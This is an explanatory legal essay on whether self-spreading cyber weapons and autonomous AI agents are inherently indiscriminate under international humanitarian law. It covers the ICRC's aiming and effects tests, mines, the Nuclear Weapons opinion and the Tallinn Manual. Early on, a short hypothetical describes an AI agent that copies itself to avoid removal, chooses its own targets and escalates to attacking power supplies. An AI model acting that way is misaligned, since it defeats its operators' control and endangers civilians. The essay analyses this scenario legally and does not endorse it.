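# Could self-propagating cyber weapons and autonomous AI agents be inherently indiscriminate weapons?

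## What is being asked, and when do the laws of war apply?

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids some weapons no matter who the target is. These include weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because their users cannot aim them at a specific military target or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The usual example is a biological weapon. Soldiers may release a germ over an enemy base, but it then infects anyone it reaches. The question is whether the same ban can cover software, such as programs that copy themselves and AI systems that choose their own targets.

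In a hypothetical war between two states, one releases a program that copies itself from computer to computer through ordinary civilian networks, including those of offices, internet providers and perhaps a hospital. On each machine, the program checks for a model of controller that the enemy uses in its air-defence radars. It shuts the controller down if it finds one, and otherwise only copies itself onward. The people who released it do not know which computers it will pass through, how many copies will exist in a week, or which radar will fail first, and they may have no way to call it back.

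Calling this program "out of control" can mean that it picks the targets, that it copies itself, or that it changes after launch. A weapon can have any one of these properties without the others, and the law may treat each property differently.

### Acting, spreading and adapting

Acting means that the system itself selects what to strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian body that promotes IHL, uses this property to define autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that, once a human has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. This does not require AI. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous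 weapons, though unsophisticated ones, along with some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they detect something to hit). A mine stays where someone put it and works the same way every day, yet it acts alone, and the person who laid it does not know who or what will set it off. The definition excludes a missile that only steers itself towards a target someone has already chosen.

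A program spreads when it copies itself to other computers without a human ordering each step. One that does this over a network is called a worm. An example of spreading alone would be a worm that enters every machine with a certain unpatched flaw, leaves a harmless text file and moves on. It has no target to find, and its method never changes. Its author has lost control only of where it goes and how many copies there are.

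Adapting means a system's behaviour or goals can change after launch, through learning or replanning. A radar jammer could adapt without acting or spreading. Suppose an operator points it at one enemy radar, and its software learns during the mission which signals work best. A human chose the target and there is only one jammer, but by the end of the mission it may be transmitting signals that nobody has tested.

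An AI agent could combine all three. Such an agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal with little or no human input. Its operators might tell it to keep the enemy's air defences offline for a week. It could copy itself onto new machines to avoid removal, select which systems to disrupt, and switch to another approach, such as attacking the power supply, when the first one fails. The program in the opening case acts and spreads but does not adapt, because it applies the same check on the ten-thousandth machine as on the first. Engineers can examine that check before release, which helps them tell a lawyer what the program will do.

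The operator of a weapon that acts on its own does not know which object it will strike, or when. If the weapon spreads, the operator does not know how far its effects will reach, and if it adapts, whether tests done before launch still describe it. Militaries have some experience of managing the first kind of uncertainty. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a human supervising in real time. Many of these weapons are also fixed in place. So autonomy by itself seems compatible with fairly tight limits, at least as armed forces have mostly used it so far. A weapon that copies itself is much harder to contain. On adaptation, the ICRC is particularly worried about machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, which in its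 view could make the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

### Targets, weapons and uses of weapons

IHL requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between military objectives and civilian objects. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation gives a definite military advantage. Everything else is a civilian object, and attackers may not target it. Some objects, such as warships, are military objectives by nature. Others become military objectives through use, such as a civilian telephone exchange that carries an army's command traffic. The second kind is harder for any automatic system to recognise, because the exchange looks the same before and after the army starts using it.

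In the opening case, the radar controllers are military objectives, and most of the computers the program copies itself onto along the way are civilian objects. States and experts disagree about what counts as an attack in cyberspace, and the definition determines whether the program "attacked" those civilian computers by copying itself onto them.

The law also distinguishes between a banned weapon and a banned use of a lawful weapon. A soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a crowded market carries out an unlawful, indiscriminate attack, but the rifle remains a lawful weapon. Even a careful commander with a legitimate target may not use a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature.

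Indiscriminate attacks and indiscriminate weapons are easy to confuse because the legal texts define them in overlapping terms. The ICRC's study of customary law, in its rule on the *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, lists attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with a means of combat that cannot be so directed, and attacks with a means of combat whose effects cannot be limited. A soldier can carry out the first kind of attack with almost any weapon. The other two depend on what the weapon can do, and the ICRC derives the ban on indiscriminate weapons from them. States may therefore keep a worm that is merely easy to misuse, though they must take care how they release it, but they may not use a worm that is indiscriminate by nature.

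### Which rules bind which states

States make IHL through treaties, which bind the states that join them, and through custom. Customary law grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds states whether or not they have signed anything. The practice must be "widespread, representative and virtually uniform", said Els Debuf, who headed the ICRC's work on customary law, in remarks published by the Charity & Security Network. A state that consistently opposed a particular rule while it was forming, called a "persistent objector", is exempt from that rule. Armed groups have obligations too, because the rules for conflicts between a state and an armed group, or between such groups, apply to every party, as the ICRC's *Customary IHL* explains.

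The most important treaty for this subject is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that codifies the rules on targeting and weapons in wars between states. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' official list, *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949*, shows 174 parties, including China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Andorra became the 175th party when it acceded on 19 June 2025, according to the department's *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2025).

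Several states with large armed forces are not parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it. The Swiss list of parties and signatories does not include Israel, India or Türkiye. The protocol's articles do not bind these six states as treaty law, including Article 36, which requires a weapons review, a legal check of any new weapon, means or method of warfare.

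The ban on indiscriminate weapons binds these states through customary law instead, and the evidence for that is fairly strong. In its customary law study, the ICRC cites official statements by India and the United States and an Israeli military manual that use all or part of the protocol's definition of indiscriminate attacks. It found no official practice to the contrary. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has also called the ban on weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets an "intransgressible" principle of customary law. There was little opposition even in 1977, when states adopted the article containing the definition by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it because it thought the wording was so complex that it would hamper defence against an invader, but entered no reservation on the point when it later joined the protocol.

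The part of the definition about effects that cannot be limited is weaker than the rest, and it matters for worms. The mine protocols of a separate weapons treaty repeat most of the definition but omit this part, and the ICRC concedes that it "begs the question" of what the limits are. So a state may accept the ban without reservation and still argue that the ban does not prohibit a given piece of self-propagating code.

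### How much weight the other texts carry

Hardly any treaty text mentions software, so much of the argument takes place in non-binding documents, which are useful for different purposes.

The ICRC has an unusual standing for a private organisation because states have formally entrusted it with working for the understanding of IHL and preparing its development. Courts and military lawyers give weight to its readings, but a state can reject them. In 2005 it published a study of customary law that identified 161 rules. Critics have objected to the study's method ever since, and the ICRC acknowledges in *Twenty years on* (2025) that the criticism continues. In its 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC interprets current law and also asks states for a new treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. That request is not evidence that current law already contains the whole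 prohibition.

The Tallinn Manual, published in 2013 with a second edition in 2017, restates how international law applies to cyber operations. Lawyers and other specialists wrote it in a personal capacity. It does not bind states, although their legal advisers consult it. It is often most useful where it records that the experts could not agree.

In Geneva, 128 states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2021) explains that this treaty applies general customary rules, including the ban on indiscriminate weapons, to specific weapons, and that its protocols bind the states that accept them. The documents from the current talks do not bind states. In 2019 the CCW states reaffirmed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which is good evidence of a shared view but created no new rule.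 Since 2023 their expert group has had the task of formulating "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty. The group must proceed by consensus, so its drafts show what states might accept, but any state can still reject them.

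### When IHL applies

All of these rules apply only to armed conflict, or at least to weapons meant for it. In *Cyber Warfare*, an ICRC interview, the organization's legal expert Tilman Rodenhäuser says that IHL does not apply to most of the cyber operations that happen every day, such as crime and espionage. Some governments in UN talks have contested whether IHL applies to cyber operations even in wartime. Rodenhäuser says it would be absurd if the law protected a hospital from a missile but left its computers and medical devices open to attack. He adds that hardly any practitioners dispute that IHL applies to cyber operations in wartime.

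Whether an armed conflict exists is a question of fact, and no declaration of war is necessary. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) adopts the definition of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which for wars between states is "a resort to armed force between States". The ICRC says a minor skirmish can be enough, and so can a single attack to which the victim never responds. But the act must be attributable to a state, and it must be hostile rather than a mistake. Fighting between a state and an armed group has to reach a higher intensity before IHL applies. No central authority decides whether a conflict exists, so the parties classify the situation themselves, and they may disagree.

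This scheme is hard to apply to cyber operations. Experts generally accept that an operation with physical effects like those of a bomb would start an armed conflict between states. According to the same ICRC paper, the law is unsettled for operations that only disrupt or disable digital systems. The problem doesn't arise in the opening case because the two states are already at war. If they were at peace, and the program switched the radars off for an hour without damaging anything, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether IHL applied.

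Most well-known worms spread outside any armed conflict. The ICRC's *Cyber operations and harmful information* says that recent cyber operations in general took place "primarily outside armed conflicts" and showed that malware can spread around the globe instantly. A criminal gang that releases a worm for ransom breaks other laws, but it cannot start a war between states unless it is acting for a state. Publicly acknowledged cyber operations within a war are much rarer. *Twenty years on* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020) lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia as having disclosed such operations against the Islamic State group. Well-known worms are therefore useful evidence of how spreading code behaves, but weak precedents for how states apply IHL to it.

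Some obligations begin in peacetime. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons, for example, forbid their parties to stockpile these weapons at any time. The Article 36 weapons review also comes before any fighting, since it covers weapons a state is still developing or acquiring. A military lawyer may therefore have to decide whether a self-copying program is indiscriminate by nature before anyone has released it, based only on its design, test results and intended use.

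## When is a weapon indiscriminate by its nature?

The treaty text behind the ban on indiscriminate weapons is an article about attacks. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces, prohibits indiscriminate attacks and contains the three-part definition that the ICRC's study repeats:

- (a) attacks that are "not directed at a specific military objective"
- (b) attacks with a weapon or method that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective"
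- (c) attacks with a weapon or method whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol"

In each case, the attack must also, as a result, be "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction". A weapon that scatters widely does not meet the definition if no civilians or civilian objects are within its reach.

Rule 71 of the ICRC's customary law study bans the weapons themselves. As The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes it, the rule covers weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", but that phrase does not identify which weapons qualify. Lawyers usually decide this with two tests, and a weapon is unlawful if it fails either the aiming test from subparagraph (b) or the effects test from (c). The ICRC follows this approach in its 2026 paper on autonomous weapons. The weapons-law specialists Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg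 (2021) use the same tests in *Weapons Law as It Applies to Nuclear Weapons* and add that these concern "the lawfulness of the weapon as such", not of a particular attack. The Tallinn Manual's Rule 105 applies the ban to cyber weapons.

### The aiming test

No weapon hits its target every time, and the law sets no minimum accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by "circular error probable", which the military-law scholar Michael Schmitt defines as the radius of the circle within which half of the weapons fall. Suppose a rocket has a circular error probable of one kilometre, and its misses scatter evenly in all directions in a bell-curve pattern. The chance that it lands within r kilometres of the aiming point is 1 − 2^(−r²). For a command post 100 metres in radius, that is about 0.7 percent, or one rocket in 145. For a tank training ground three kilometres in radius, it is 99.8 percent. So whether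 an attacker can "direct" this rocket at a military objective depends heavily on the objective. If the command post is in a city, nearly every rocket that misses it will hit something civilian.

The classic examples are the V-1 and V-2, which Germany fired at London from 1944. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft. An autopilot held its course, and a counter put it into a dive after a preset distance. The V-2 was a ballistic missile, guided only while its engine burned, for roughly the first minute of flight. German crews could aim either weapon at London, but not at a particular factory or ministry there. According to a United Nations chapter on missiles, the V-2 "came to be used as a weapon of terror". *Commentary on the Additional Protocols* (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, 1987), the main commentary on the protocol, gives the V-2 as its example of a weapon that nobody can aim exactly.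 A 1976 US Air Force legal pamphlet cites the V-1 and the unguided incendiary balloons that Japan let drift across the Pacific.

The number of civilians a weapon kills does not determine whether it is indiscriminate by its nature. *Air War and the Law of War*, by the US military lawyer Parks (1990), cites figures from a history of Britain's air defences showing that V-1 flying bombs killed 6,184 civilians in Britain and V-2 rockets killed 2,754. Ordinary bombing killed 51,509, nearly six times as many as the two V-weapons together. Bombing could also be very inaccurate. The Butt Report, a British government study from 1941, found that only about one in three of the night bombers whose crews claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. But that inaccuracy came largely from how air forces used the bombs, since crews could drop the same bombs much more accurately in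 daylight or from a lower height, while V-2 crews had no better way to use their rockets.

The closest a court has come to ruling on the aiming test is the case of Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, who ordered a rocket attack on Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995. His forces fired the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket whose warhead releases hundreds of small bomblets, from close to its maximum range. The rockets killed seven people and injured more than 200. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the indictment in 1996, it examined cluster bombs under customary law, including, according to the ICRC, the ban on means of warfare that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. The tribunal convicted Martić in 2007. The judges found that the Orkan could not hit specific targets because of "its characteristics and the firing range in this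 specific instance", and called it an indiscriminate weapon.

Those two findings are hard to reconcile. If the firing range was part of the problem, the same rocket might be lawful at 20 kilometres against a large troop concentration, which would make the Zagreb attack an unlawful use of a lawful weapon. The judges also did not need to decide whether the Orkan was unlawful everywhere, since firing it into a city was a crime either way. The case is therefore a weak precedent for banning a weapon outright. It is better evidence that a court would apply the aiming test by looking at both the weapon's design and how its owners used it. Martić also could not have defended himself by saying that he had nothing more accurate, because the prohibitions on indiscriminate attacks are "absolute and not subject to feasibility" (ICRC, 2020).

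According to the ICRC, the performance of a weapon that selects its own targets depends on four things: whether the target profile describes only military objectives, whether the sensor correctly detects the features in that profile, whether the software or fuse reliably triggers the strike, and whether the strike lands where it should. A missile that homes in on radar signals could do the last three well and still hit a fishing boat if its target profile was carelessly written and matched the boat's radar.

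### The effects test

A weapon that hits its intended target can also be unlawful because nobody can limit its effects afterwards. The 1987 commentary by Sandoz and colleagues gives bacteriological weapons and poisoned drinking water as examples. Someone who poisons a garrison's well is aiming at a military target but cannot control who drinks from it. The commentary does not bind states, but it carries some weight as evidence of what they meant, because most of its authors attended the negotiations of 1974 to 1977 in the ICRC's delegation.

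The ICRC interprets state practice as treating weapons as indiscriminate if nobody can control them "in time and space" and they will probably hit both soldiers and civilians. Its example, biological weapons, comes from the same Air Force pamphlet. After launch, their effects escape the launcher's control, may reach both combatants and civilians, and "necessarily create a risk of excessive civilian casualties".

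Limiting a weapon's effects in space and limiting them in time are separate problems. Plague is mainly hard to limit in space, because infected people carry it to places the attacker never chose. Anthrax rarely passes between people, but its spores last. British scientists tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard during the Second World War, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990. A weapon whose effects stay within a known area may still fail the test if they persist long after the soldiers have left and civilians have returned.

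The hardest words to interpret in subparagraph (c) are "as required by this Protocol". Every explosion throws fragments somewhere its user did not intend, and the law tolerates some of this. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) suggests the limit. It treats an attack as indiscriminate if it may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Read together with the pamphlet's reference to "excessive" casualties, the rule suggests that a weapon fails the effects test only if it escapes its user's control and the harm it then does to civilians is likely to be excessive. A weapon whose effects spread very widely but do almost no harm to anything civilian might therefore pass.

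Some effects are hard to limit only because the attacker chose too much force. Sandoz and colleagues give the example of a ten-ton bomb used to destroy a single building when a smaller weapon would do. Neighbouring buildings will certainly suffer, but the same bomb might be lawful against an isolated fortress. They observe that in most cases an attack is indiscriminate because of how the weapon was used rather than its nature.

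Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg list what a lawyer would examine when reviewing a nuclear weapon: the extent of the blast, the amount of fallout, how far the material is likely to spread, what it does to human health, whether anyone can direct or limit these effects, and how long they last. Nearly all of these have equivalents for other weapons. The list helps the reviewer consider each effect separately, which is useful because a warhead with a contained blast may still produce fallout that drifts across a border.

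### The case of mines

Anti-personnel mines are hard to classify under either test. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, so in one sense nobody can direct it at a soldier. But an army can lay mines around a base, fence the field, put up signs and keep a map, so that the people most likely to step on one are attacking troops. Many mines stay live for decades, though, and a field that was well marked during the war may have no fence left when farmers return.

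States at first restricted where and how armies could lay mines, and only later, in the Ottawa treaty of 1997, did many of them ban anti-personnel mines altogether. The ICRC says armies had used mines far less restrictively than other weapons that act on their own, with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences". Mines are therefore good evidence that instructions about careful use may not be enough when a weapon stays active after its user has gone. But this history does little to show that the general rule bans such weapons by itself. The ICRC's own customary law study requires "particular care" from those who lay mines, which would make little sense if custom already banned all of them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty, so they evidently believe that they can lawfully use anti-personnel mines without it.

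### Does one lawful use save a weapon?

Almost any weapon can be used somewhere without endangering civilians. A V-2 fired at an army camped alone in a desert, for example, would have endangered only soldiers. If one such use is enough to make a weapon lawful, hardly any weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

The 1987 commentary on Article 36, the article on weapons reviews, says a state must determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon in its "normal or expected use", in some or all circumstances. The state does not have to foresee every misuse, because "almost any weapon can be misused in a way that would be prohibited", according to the passage as it appears in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. The same focus on expected use should stop a state from relying on far-fetched lawful uses. If an army buys a rocket to fire at cities, the possibility of firing it lawfully in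 an empty desert is irrelevant.

This standard leaves open how many of a weapon's normal uses must be lawful. The permissive reading requires only one realistic kind of lawful use. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* describes inherently indiscriminate weapons as those "incapable of being used" in accordance with distinction and proportionality. On the strict reading, which the ICRC adopts in its 2026 paper, a weapon must be capable of lawful use "in all of the normal or expected circumstances".

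The permissive reading could leave the category empty. Even a germ could in theory pass, if someone released it on a warship in mid-ocean whose crew would meet nobody else until they had recovered. The strict reading, taken literally, would ban too much. Armies expect to use howitzers near towns as well as in open country, and there are streets into which no gunner can lawfully fire one, but no state considers the howitzer a banned weapon for that reason. Other ICRC documents are less absolute. The ICRC's text on Article 36 says that a weapon may pass when used in one way and fail when used in another, and its guide to weapons reviews says that nobody can assess a weapon "in isolation from its expected method of use". A reviewer following these texts could approve the howitzer for some uses and forbid others.

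It seems most defensible to take a position between the two readings and judge a weapon by the uses for which a state designs it, buys it and trains its soldiers. If most of those uses are unlawful, one unusual lawful use should not keep the weapon from counting as indiscriminate by nature. If the state confines the weapon to lawful uses, and there is good reason to believe it will keep to them, then use in a desert, for example, is the weapon's normal use rather than a hypothetical exception.

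### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

Judges of the International Court of Justice have argued over this question. In 1996, at the request of the UN General Assembly, the Court gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In that opinion, the Court called the ban on indiscriminate weapons "intransgressible". It also observed that nobody can contain the destructive power of nuclear weapons in space or time, which is very close to the language of the effects test.

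Even so, the Court held only that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" violate IHL. It could not decide whether such threat or use would be lawful for a state defending its very survival. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Some states had argued that they could use small nuclear weapons "cleanly" against isolated targets. The Court replied that none of them had described the precise circumstances in which this would happen, or shown that a limited use would not escalate. A state that defends a weapon by saying it could be used in an empty desert should therefore expect to have to specify where it would use the weapon and explain why the conflict would not spread.

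Several judges attached opinions of their own, in which they defined an indiscriminate weapon in different ways:

| Judge | When is a weapon unlawful in itself? | Result for nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins | When no one can target it at a military objective only, even if collateral harm occurs | Depends on the particular weapon |
| Guillaume | When it is "blind", meaning that it cannot distinguish civilian from military targets | Not necessarily blind |
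| Bedjaoui | Also speaks of "blind" weapons | Blind by their very nature |
| Schwebel | Looks at the circumstances of each use | Some uses might be lawful |
| Koroma | When its known characteristics would violate the law in any circumstances | Always unlawful |

Schwebel thought that a nuclear strike on an army in a desert might be discriminate and proportionate in some circumstances and not in others, and that a nuclear depth charge against a submarine about to launch its missiles might well be lawful. Koroma considered the circumstances irrelevant because, in his view, the weapon's characteristics settled the matter. Guillaume and Bedjaoui both asked whether the weapon was "blind" and reached opposite results, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about the facts. Nuclear weapons were 50 years old and states had tested them some two thousand times, yet the judges still could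 not agree, so judges are unlikely to agree quickly about a new weapon.

Higgins's wording has appealed to lawyers because it allows for side effects. A weapon that can be aimed at a military objective alone passes her test even if some civilians suffer. But the test covers only aiming, so on its own it would be a poor guide to germs, which an attacker can release precisely where the enemy is even if they then spread to civilians.

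### Is the effects test part of custom?

States that have joined Additional Protocol I have accepted the effects test in subparagraph (c) as treaty law. The test binds the United States, India, Israel and other states outside the protocol only if it is also customary international law.

There are some reasons to doubt that the effects test is customary law. The ICRC's study bases Rule 71 on the aiming test alone. For the effects test, the ICRC offers a "logical argument" that the law should prohibit weapons whose effects exceed the limits it sets, which is weaker evidence of custom than a record of what states do. In 1981 an international Red Cross conference, in which governments take part, urged parties to conflicts not to use means that they cannot direct at specific military targets "and whose effects cannot be limited". The word "and" could mean that a weapon has to fail both tests.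 Several NATO states also declared when they joined the protocol that its new rules did not cover nuclear weapons. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg point out that these states may regard both tests as new in 1977, because nobody had set them out as rules of law before then.

The evidence on the other side is better. According to the ICRC, a report from the negotiations recorded general agreement that a proper definition of indiscriminate attacks included all three types. The Air Force pamphlet is particularly useful because the United States never joined the protocol and issued the pamphlet a year before states adopted it. The pamphlet already described weapons that soldiers can aim well but whose effects they cannot control. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg themselves conclude that both tests are now customary law, which binds all states, for every weapon except nuclear ones.

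So the effects test probably binds every state. What it covers is less certain, because most of the agreement concerns biological weapons, which a separate treaty already bans. A government could accept the test and still deny that it applies to a weapon whose uncontrolled effects are milder than disease.

### Does the rule work without a specific treaty?

France took the most restrictive position in the Nuclear Weapons proceedings, arguing that a weapon is illegal as indiscriminate by nature only if a specific rule prohibits it. Much of the history of weapons bans fits this view. *Modern Weaponry and Warfare*, a study of how governments apply Article 36, notes that neither the Geneva Conventions nor their protocols prohibit a specific, easily identifiable weapon. States banned biological weapons by treaty in 1972, chemical weapons in 1993, anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions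 in 2008. They might not have negotiated these treaties if the general rule had already banned the weapons.

One answer is that Rule 71, the general rule, forbids only the use of a weapon, whereas the treaties also forbid states to make it, keep it or pass it on. The treaties also settle arguments about whether a particular weapon meets the test. Most of the states that addressed the point before the Court relied on the general rule itself, whichever side they were on. In the Martić case in 1996, the Yugoslavia tribunal noted that no provision formally banned cluster bombs, but still applied the general rules. The ICRC likewise treats the ban on indiscriminate effects as applying to "all weapons". A weapons review under Article 36 would also have little purpose if a new weapon, which by definition has no treaty of its own, could never break a general rule.

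France's position therefore looks like a minority view, and probably a mistaken one, though it describes fairly well what happens in practice. The ICRC's study lists many weapons that at least one state has called indiscriminate, including mines, cluster bombs, Scud missiles and the V-weapons, but finds too little agreement to conclude that customary law bans all of them. The general rule alone can make a new weapon unlawful, but a state that wants to keep the weapon will usually be able to argue that the rule doesn't prohibit it.

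### Questions to put to any weapon

A reviewer can apply both tests to a rocket, a germ or a program by answering these questions. The weapon fails the aiming test if the answer to question 2 is "no". It fails the effects test if the answer to question 3 is "no" and the answer to question 4 is "yes".

1. What is the weapon for, and how do the forces that will have it really expect to use it?
2. In those uses, can they direct it at a specific military objective with reasonable reliability?
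3. Can they keep its effects within limits, both in how far these reach and in how long they last?
4. If not, are the effects likely to strike civilians or civilian objects without distinction, and to do them excessive harm?
5. Would a careful commander with the same weapon get the same result? If not, the problem is probably the attack and not the weapon.
6. If the weapon passes in some normal uses and fails in others, can its owners reliably confine it to the lawful ones?

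## Is self-spreading code a weapon, and is its spread an attack?

The ban on indiscriminate weapons can apply to a worm only if the worm is a weapon, or at least a means or method of warfare. The effects test also counts only effects that legally qualify as harm. Rockets and germs clearly meet both conditions, but software may not.

If copying a file onto a civilian computer does no harm that the law recognises, it may not matter how many civilian computers the program reaches while searching for enemy radar controllers.

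"Means of warfare" are weapons and the equipment for using them, such as a missile launcher or a guidance radar. "Methods of warfare" are ways of fighting, which need not involve a weapon. Starving civilians, for example, is a prohibited method. Additional Protocol I uses both terms without defining them, and Biller and Schmitt found no effort to define them in the negotiating record (*Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, 2019).

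### The Tallinn Manual's definitions

Under Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is an attack, whether offensive or defensive, if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The definition depends on the harm expected at the time, so an operation that fails can still be an attack.

Rule 103 covers means and methods. Its commentary defines a cyber weapon as anything used, designed or intended to be used to cause the harm described in Rule 92, and it expressly includes software. Methods are the "tactics, techniques, and procedures" of cyber hostilities. They can include operations that fall short of an attack, such as interfering with the enemy's communications.

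The definition of a weapon therefore depends on the definition of an attack. A worm that only leaves a harmless text file on each machine is not a weapon under Rule 103, because nobody designed it or uses it to cause damage. A worm that makes pumps overheat and burn out is a weapon. The radar program is harder to classify because it switches controllers off without breaking them. Whether it is a weapon depends on whether a controller that has stopped working counts as "damaged".

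### The argument that code is never a weapon

All the experts behind the second edition of the Tallinn Manual regarded malware as a weapon. Two years later, Michael Schmitt, who edited that edition, and Jeffrey Biller, a US Air Force lawyer, argued that code cannot be a weapon or any other means of warfare.

Biller and Schmitt asked what undisputed weapons, from clubs and bullets to radiation, chemicals and germs, have in common in the way they do damage. They concluded that a means of warfare must be designed to injure or damage, and must do so directly, with no other device or action in between. They call this direct harm a "terminal effect". It need not involve a transfer of energy, since germs transfer none, and it need not be immediate, since radiation may take years to make someone ill.

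They argue that code never has a terminal effect because it is "nothing more than a communicated set of instructions". The harm comes when the target computer carries out the instructions, even if it only deletes its own files. They compare this to an air traffic controller who tells a pilot with a faulty altimeter that the plane is at two thousand feet when it is at five hundred. The plane crashes and the controller is to blame, but nobody would call the controller's words a weapon.

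The comparison with germs is the weakest part of this argument. Biller and Schmitt say that a biological virus differs from code because the infected body "need not take any action". But the virus reproduces by getting a cell to read the virus's genes and build copies with the cell's own machinery, which is very close to what a worm does to a computer. If the virus counts as a weapon, it is hard to see why the worm could not count as one too.

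Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, takes a simpler view, closer to the Tallinn Manual's, that the critical factor for any weapon is its injurious or damaging effect. Australia's guide to weapons reviews likewise defines a weapon as a device "whether tangible or intangible". The US Department of Defense treats some destructive viruses as weapons, while cautioning that not all cyber capabilities are. The view that cyber capabilities are not weapons has some official support but seems to be a minority position. A 2018 US Air Force instruction states that they are not weapons, though it still requires lawyers to review them, and British military doctrine mostly avoids the term "cyber weapon". When Biller and Schmitt wrote, neither government had publicly explained its wording.

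### What would change if they were right

The ban would mostly still apply even if self-spreading code were not a weapon, because Article 51(4) covers any "method or means of combat". Biller and Schmitt accept that a cyber operation is a method of warfare when people use it to harm or interfere with enemy forces or civilians. They also think the customary ban covers methods. A state outside the protocol could still point out that Rule 71 of the ICRC's study mentions only weapons, and argue that customary law does not ban any code as such.

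The larger change would be in what lawyers review. On Biller and Schmitt's account, a method is a general category of technique, such as phishing or flooding a server with traffic, so a state would review the category and not each program. They have practical reasons for preferring this. Operators often tailor code to a single flaw in a single system, and sometimes write it during the operation. (Most of the Tallinn experts dealt with the same difficulty by accepting advice from the commander's own lawyer in place of a formal review.)

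Reviewing self-spreading code only as a category would miss important differences between programs. Two worms may use the same technique and differ only in one line, which makes one of them stop after a week. A lawyer who approves "worms" as a method would never look at that line. Reviewers could also define the category to get the answer they want, since "self-spreading code" includes some programs that stay within limits, while "self-spreading code with no limits" includes none. And a state outside Additional Protocol I might have no legal duty to review the method at all, since Biller and Schmitt do not think customary international law requires it.

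Their view would also affect neutral countries. A 1907 treaty forbids states at war from moving munitions across neutral territory, and a majority of the Tallinn experts applied this rule to malware passing through neutral networks. If code is only a communication, the rule does not apply, and states at war may send a worm through a neutral country's networks, just as they may send a telegram.

### How much harm makes an attack?

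Under Article 49 of the protocol, an attack is any act of "violence against the adversary", whether by the attacking or the defending side. An operation can be an attack because its consequences are violent, even if it begins with a few keystrokes. According to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a page kept by a NATO-accredited cyber research centre in Tallinn, it is widely accepted that cyber operations are attacks if they can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. There is disagreement about whether an operation is also an attack if it stops computers from working without physically damaging them.

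The answer decides whether an operation is an attack at all, and so whether most targeting rules apply. If they do apply, it also decides which side effects on civilians count. The Tallinn experts thought that an operation that does no qualifying damage to its target can still be an attack because of the damage it does to bystanders.

Israel has made the fullest case for counting only physical damage when deciding whether a cyber operation is an attack. Roy Schöndorf of its justice ministry said in 2020 that "mere loss or impairment of functionality" is not enough. He pointed out that states have never treated some types of electronic warfare, economic sanctions or the seizure of property as attacks. On this view, loss of function matters only when it leads to physical damage, as when someone cuts the power at a military airfield and an aircraft crashes. Denmark also requires injury, death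 or physical damage, but it counts foreseeable secondary effects.

In the passage of the 2013 Tallinn Manual that *The Law of Attack in Cyberspace* reproduces, some experts thought that interfering with an object's functionality is never damage. The majority thought it is damage if restoring functionality requires replacing physical components, but they disagreed about whether having to reinstall the operating system also counts.

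The ICRC goes further and counts as an attack any operation "designed to disable a computer or a computer network", by whatever means. France broadly agrees and includes operations after which systems "no longer provide the service for which they were implemented", even temporarily. If the effect is temporary or reversible, however, France counts the operation only when the adversary has to do something to restore the systems, such as reinstalling a network. Costa Rica leaves out that condition and would count ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays. Ireland includes loss of function because otherwise the rules might not protect civilians when someone shuts down their electricity or banking network.

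A few states use wording that could cover serious disruption that doesn't disable anything. Italy includes "disruption in the functioning of critical infrastructure" if it is more than minimal. Pakistan's statement covers any use of digital weapons that undermines the "confidentiality, integrity, and the availability" of critical civilian infrastructure. Because it lists confidentiality, it could cover stealing a hospital's records.

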